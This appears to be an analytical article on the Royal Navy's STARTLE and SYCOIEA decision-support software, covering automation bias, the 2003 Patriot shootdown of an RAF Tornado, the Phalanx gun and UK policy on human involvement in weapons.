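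Even so, a false alert from STARTLE can draw an operator away from a real threat. A sensor that turns towards one contact may stop covering another, and a radar that transmits can give away the ship's position. Roke doesn't define "assets", which might include a helicopter or drone, or say whether the crew can refuse a cue. But nothing Roke has published indicates that STARTLE can control a gun or missile.

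Leveridge, Lancaster's weapon engineer officer, called the 2021 trial "a glimpse into our highly-autonomous future" and said in the same sentence that STARTLE and SYCOIEA "augment the human warfighter". He was probably predicting how warships would develop rather than describing what STARTLE already did.

### SYCOIEA and the choice of weapon

SYCOIEA (System Coordinating Operational Interaction for Effects Assignment) is much closer to the decision to fire. CGI developed it for Dstl with two smaller firms. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes it as a research demonstrator that assesses whether contacts are threats and then recommends courses of action. Its developers built it for air attacks and later extended it to handle ships and submarines at the same time. It can advise a single ship or a group.

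Matching weapons to threats is hard to do well in one's head. As an invented example, suppose missiles A and B are approaching a ship that has time to use its interceptor against one and its gun against the other. The interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping A and a 70% chance of stopping B. The gun has a 50% chance against A but only 10% against B. Using the interceptor against B and the gun against A lets an average of 0.8 missiles through (0.3 + 0.5). The more obvious choice, using the interceptor where it works best, against A, lets through 1.1 (0.2 + 0.9). A program can compare every combination almost instantly, but an officer who distrusts a surprising answer has little time to check it.

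The government said SYCOIEA "builds upon" STARTLE, which could mean that it uses STARTLE's assessments or only that it handles the next task. SYCOIEA can evidently work alone, since Dstl used it in laboratory tests without listing STARTLE among the programs. SYCOIEA might catch a threat that STARTLE missed if it assesses contacts separately, but if it relies on STARTLE's assessment, a mistake in the alert could carry through to the weapon advice.

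Cooke and Tate write that the operator can "accept or veto" SYCOIEA's advice "depending on the automation mode". Accepting normally means nothing happens until a person agrees, while a veto suggests the response goes ahead unless a person stops it. If an operator is distracted for ten seconds, the defence is delayed in the accept mode and may proceed without any human judgement in the veto mode. Dstl's summary doesn't explain the modes, and the one the crews used in 2021 isn't public.

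### From alert to order

The published descriptions imply roughly this sequence:

| Stage | What the software does | What a person can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | STARTLE flags a contact, seeks more data and gives its reasons | The operator can check the reasons, dismiss the alert or report a contact that STARTLE missed |
| Weapon advice | SYCOIEA assesses the threats and proposes a response | An officer can accept the proposal, veto it or choose another |
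| Order | Its role probably depends on the automation mode | The principal warfare officer, acting for the captain, can order the crew to fire or hold fire |

A supersonic sea-skimming missile covers the 30 kilometres from the horizon in 44 seconds, but the crew must act sooner than that. To meet the missile five kilometres away, an interceptor averaging 900 metres a second must launch by about the 31st second, because the missile reaches that point after about 37 seconds and the interceptor needs nearly six to get there. If the radar and the two programs take ten seconds to track the missile, raise an alert and propose a weapon, people have 21 seconds left. If an operator takes ten seconds to read STARTLE's reasons, that uses almost half of the remaining time.

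In *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, Dstl researchers Tate and Cooke describe a framework with three levels: decision support, augmentation and full automation. The best level for a decision depends on factors such as time available, risk and complexity. They call for a clear policy on when a system may move between levels. They compare the problem to driver assistance in cars, where drivers must know what they are responsible for and stay aware enough to take over.

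### When advice becomes the decision

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence points against it. It can lead an operator to follow a false alert, or to overlook a threat because no alert appeared. Even diligent operators can be affected. If the software is usually right, checking it usually wastes time, and an officer who wrongly rejects a warning could lose the ship. So although officers keep the authority to decide, they have little practical reason to overrule the software.

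The closest British evidence comes from Dstl's Intelligent Ship project, which tested SYCOIEA and other programs in a simulated operations room. Military advisers played the ship's officers in a scenario about a blockade of the English Channel. In some runs each program advised its operator separately, and in others the programs exchanged information directly. After each run, the advisers answered questions about their workload, situational awareness and trust.

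In *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, Tate, Purvis and colleagues report that connecting the programs seemed to make the officers feel less rushed, particularly during air defence. But it also seemed to reduce their situational awareness in planning, transit and intelligence-gathering tasks, and to lower their trust. Reduced awareness would make a veto less effective, because people can't sensibly stop an action they don't understand. Lower trust could help, since wary operators should be less prone to automation bias.

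These results are only suggestive. The final evaluation had five runs and few operators, and the connected runs came first, so practice may explain some of the difference. The researchers measured what the officers felt. A better test of automation bias would give officers wrong advice and count how often they followed it.

### The Patriot shootdown of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry.

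The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system misidentified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The Patriot computer classified contacts partly by their flight profile, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending jet because they covered such missiles from around the world. The system also sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not respond, most likely because its equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in accordance with their rules.

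A human crew therefore made the final decision, but the inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Automation bias only partly explains why the crew fired. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for a second kind of electronic challenge. Even a sceptical crew might have fired, because the Tornado's silence supported the computer's classification.

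The case also shows a limit to Roke's promise that operators can check STARTLE's reasoning. A full explanation would have correctly shown the Patriot crew that the contact was descending, approaching and not answering. The error was in the criteria for identifying a missile, which those facts met. Similarly, a friendly strike aircraft with a broken transponder could meet all four conditions in the earlier constructed STARTLE example. To catch the mistake, the operator would need information beyond the explanation, such as a list of returning aircraft, and enough time to consult it.

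### The case for automation

STARTLE's supporters can reply that defence against missiles is a narrow task. No airliner flies a few metres above the sea at twice the speed of sound, so for a crew facing such a contact, delay is a greater danger than misidentification. This argument is strong when the threat is a supersonic sea-skimming missile, but much weaker for slower missiles and those that dive from a height, because an aircraft's path can resemble theirs, as the Tornado's did.

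Warships have also long carried weapons with far more autonomy than STARTLE. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is moved between Royal Navy and Royal Fleet Auxiliary ships, is a last defence against missiles. According to Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a House of Lords inquiry, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision once a crew activates its automatic mode. The crew make the important decision earlier, when they choose to switch that mode on.

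Watts doesn't find this precedent reassuring, because some air defence operators appear to have lost situational awareness and a working understanding of how the systems choose targets as they went from actively controlling them to passively supervising them. Watts also points to research suggesting that such weapons have already shaped what people consider an appropriate level of human control. The long use of Phalanx is therefore good evidence that navies accept automatic firing in an emergency, but it does little to show that crews can supervise it well.

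A better argument for STARTLE is that a second observer can catch human mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unaided operator misses 10% of threats and STARTLE misses 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.5% of threats (0.10 × 0.05). If the operator relies on alerts and misses half of the threats that STARTLE fails to flag, the combined rate rises to 2.5% (0.05 × 0.5). Automation bias would then make missed threats five times as common, but the crew would still miss fewer than the operator would alone. It could still make the crew worse at rejecting false alarms, which was the problem in Kuwait.

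### Awards, press coverage and Drone Wars UK

In December 2021, STARTLE won the E&T Innovation Award for Intelligent Systems in a competition hosted by the Institution of Engineering and Technology. The award shows that people outside Roke and the Navy thought well of the project. Ducat's announcement quotes Roke's managing director but none of the judges, and it includes no test results, so readers can learn little from the award about how reliably STARTLE finds threats or how operators respond to it.

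Press coverage of the 2021 trial mostly repeated official wording. Defence Online (2021) reprinted much of the government's release, including Scottish Secretary Alister Jack's statement that he was proud of the two Scottish-built ships. Marine Link (2021) repeated the government's claim about early detection. DIGIT and UKAuthority's *Royal Navy uses AI in at-sea exercise* both repeated the official description that STARTLE eases sailors' load. These articles spread the decision support claim widely but added no evidence for it.

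Drone Wars UK, which lists STARTLE among the programmes bringing AI into British warfighting, is more critical, though not of STARTLE in particular. Discussing ASGARD, an Army system for finding and striking targets, the group argues in posts including *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will inevitably cause more civilian casualties. Its *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* (2023) warns about military AI in general, saying that people may have only "nominal human control" of weapons whose reasoning is hard to follow.

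Drone Wars UK's concern about choosing targets in crowded cities has little to do with missiles over open sea, but its concern about speed is directly relevant, given the 21 seconds in the example above. The group's most relevant work is probably a 2021 report on air defence by Watts and Ingvild Bode, published with the Centre for War Studies.

### Government policy on human involvement

The government's current rule comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (June 2022), which allows AI in weapon systems but requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry's November 2024 directive, *JSP 936 Part 1*, describes the aim as "meaningful human control" exercised through such involvement.

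Neither phrase specifies how long a person must have to decide, or whether someone must approve each shot. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) makes teams of people and machines the default, but lets the level of oversight vary with the system, mission and circumstances. According to Forces News, a defence minister told Parliament in 2023 that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. The Navy uses the Phalanx gun, which has an automatic mode, so the government evidently doesn't count such guns as fully autonomous.

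On a plain reading, the 2022 rule doesn't cover STARTLE alone, because the software helps identify targets but doesn't attack them. The rule becomes relevant when a ship connects STARTLE and SYCOIEA to its weapons. JSP 936 allows for this by letting the ministry achieve control across a wider "system of systems". A proper review would therefore examine the whole sequence from alert to firing, including who chooses SYCOIEA's automation mode and when.

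Campaigners welcomed the principle but wanted more detail. Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, a statement from members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign, said it was significant that the government recognised a line machines should not cross. Drone Wars UK calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Britain's allies use similarly flexible language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

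The 2022 rule appears to have remained unchanged in 2026, although pressure to change it has grown. *UK needs autonomous killer weapons* (2026), an anonymous blog post and so a weak source, reported in June that the armed forces minister Al Carns wanted Britain to prepare for possibly "taking the human out of the loop". The post still quoted the rule as current policy. The government has since committed more than £5 billion to military AI over four years, according to Drone Wars UK.

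Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote in October that the new government had "doubled down" on its military AI ambitions. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, warned the same month that secrecy and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. On 20 October, a Foreign Office minister answering a question about international regulation promised "safe, legal and ethical" use of military AI and announced no change to the rule on human involvement (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).
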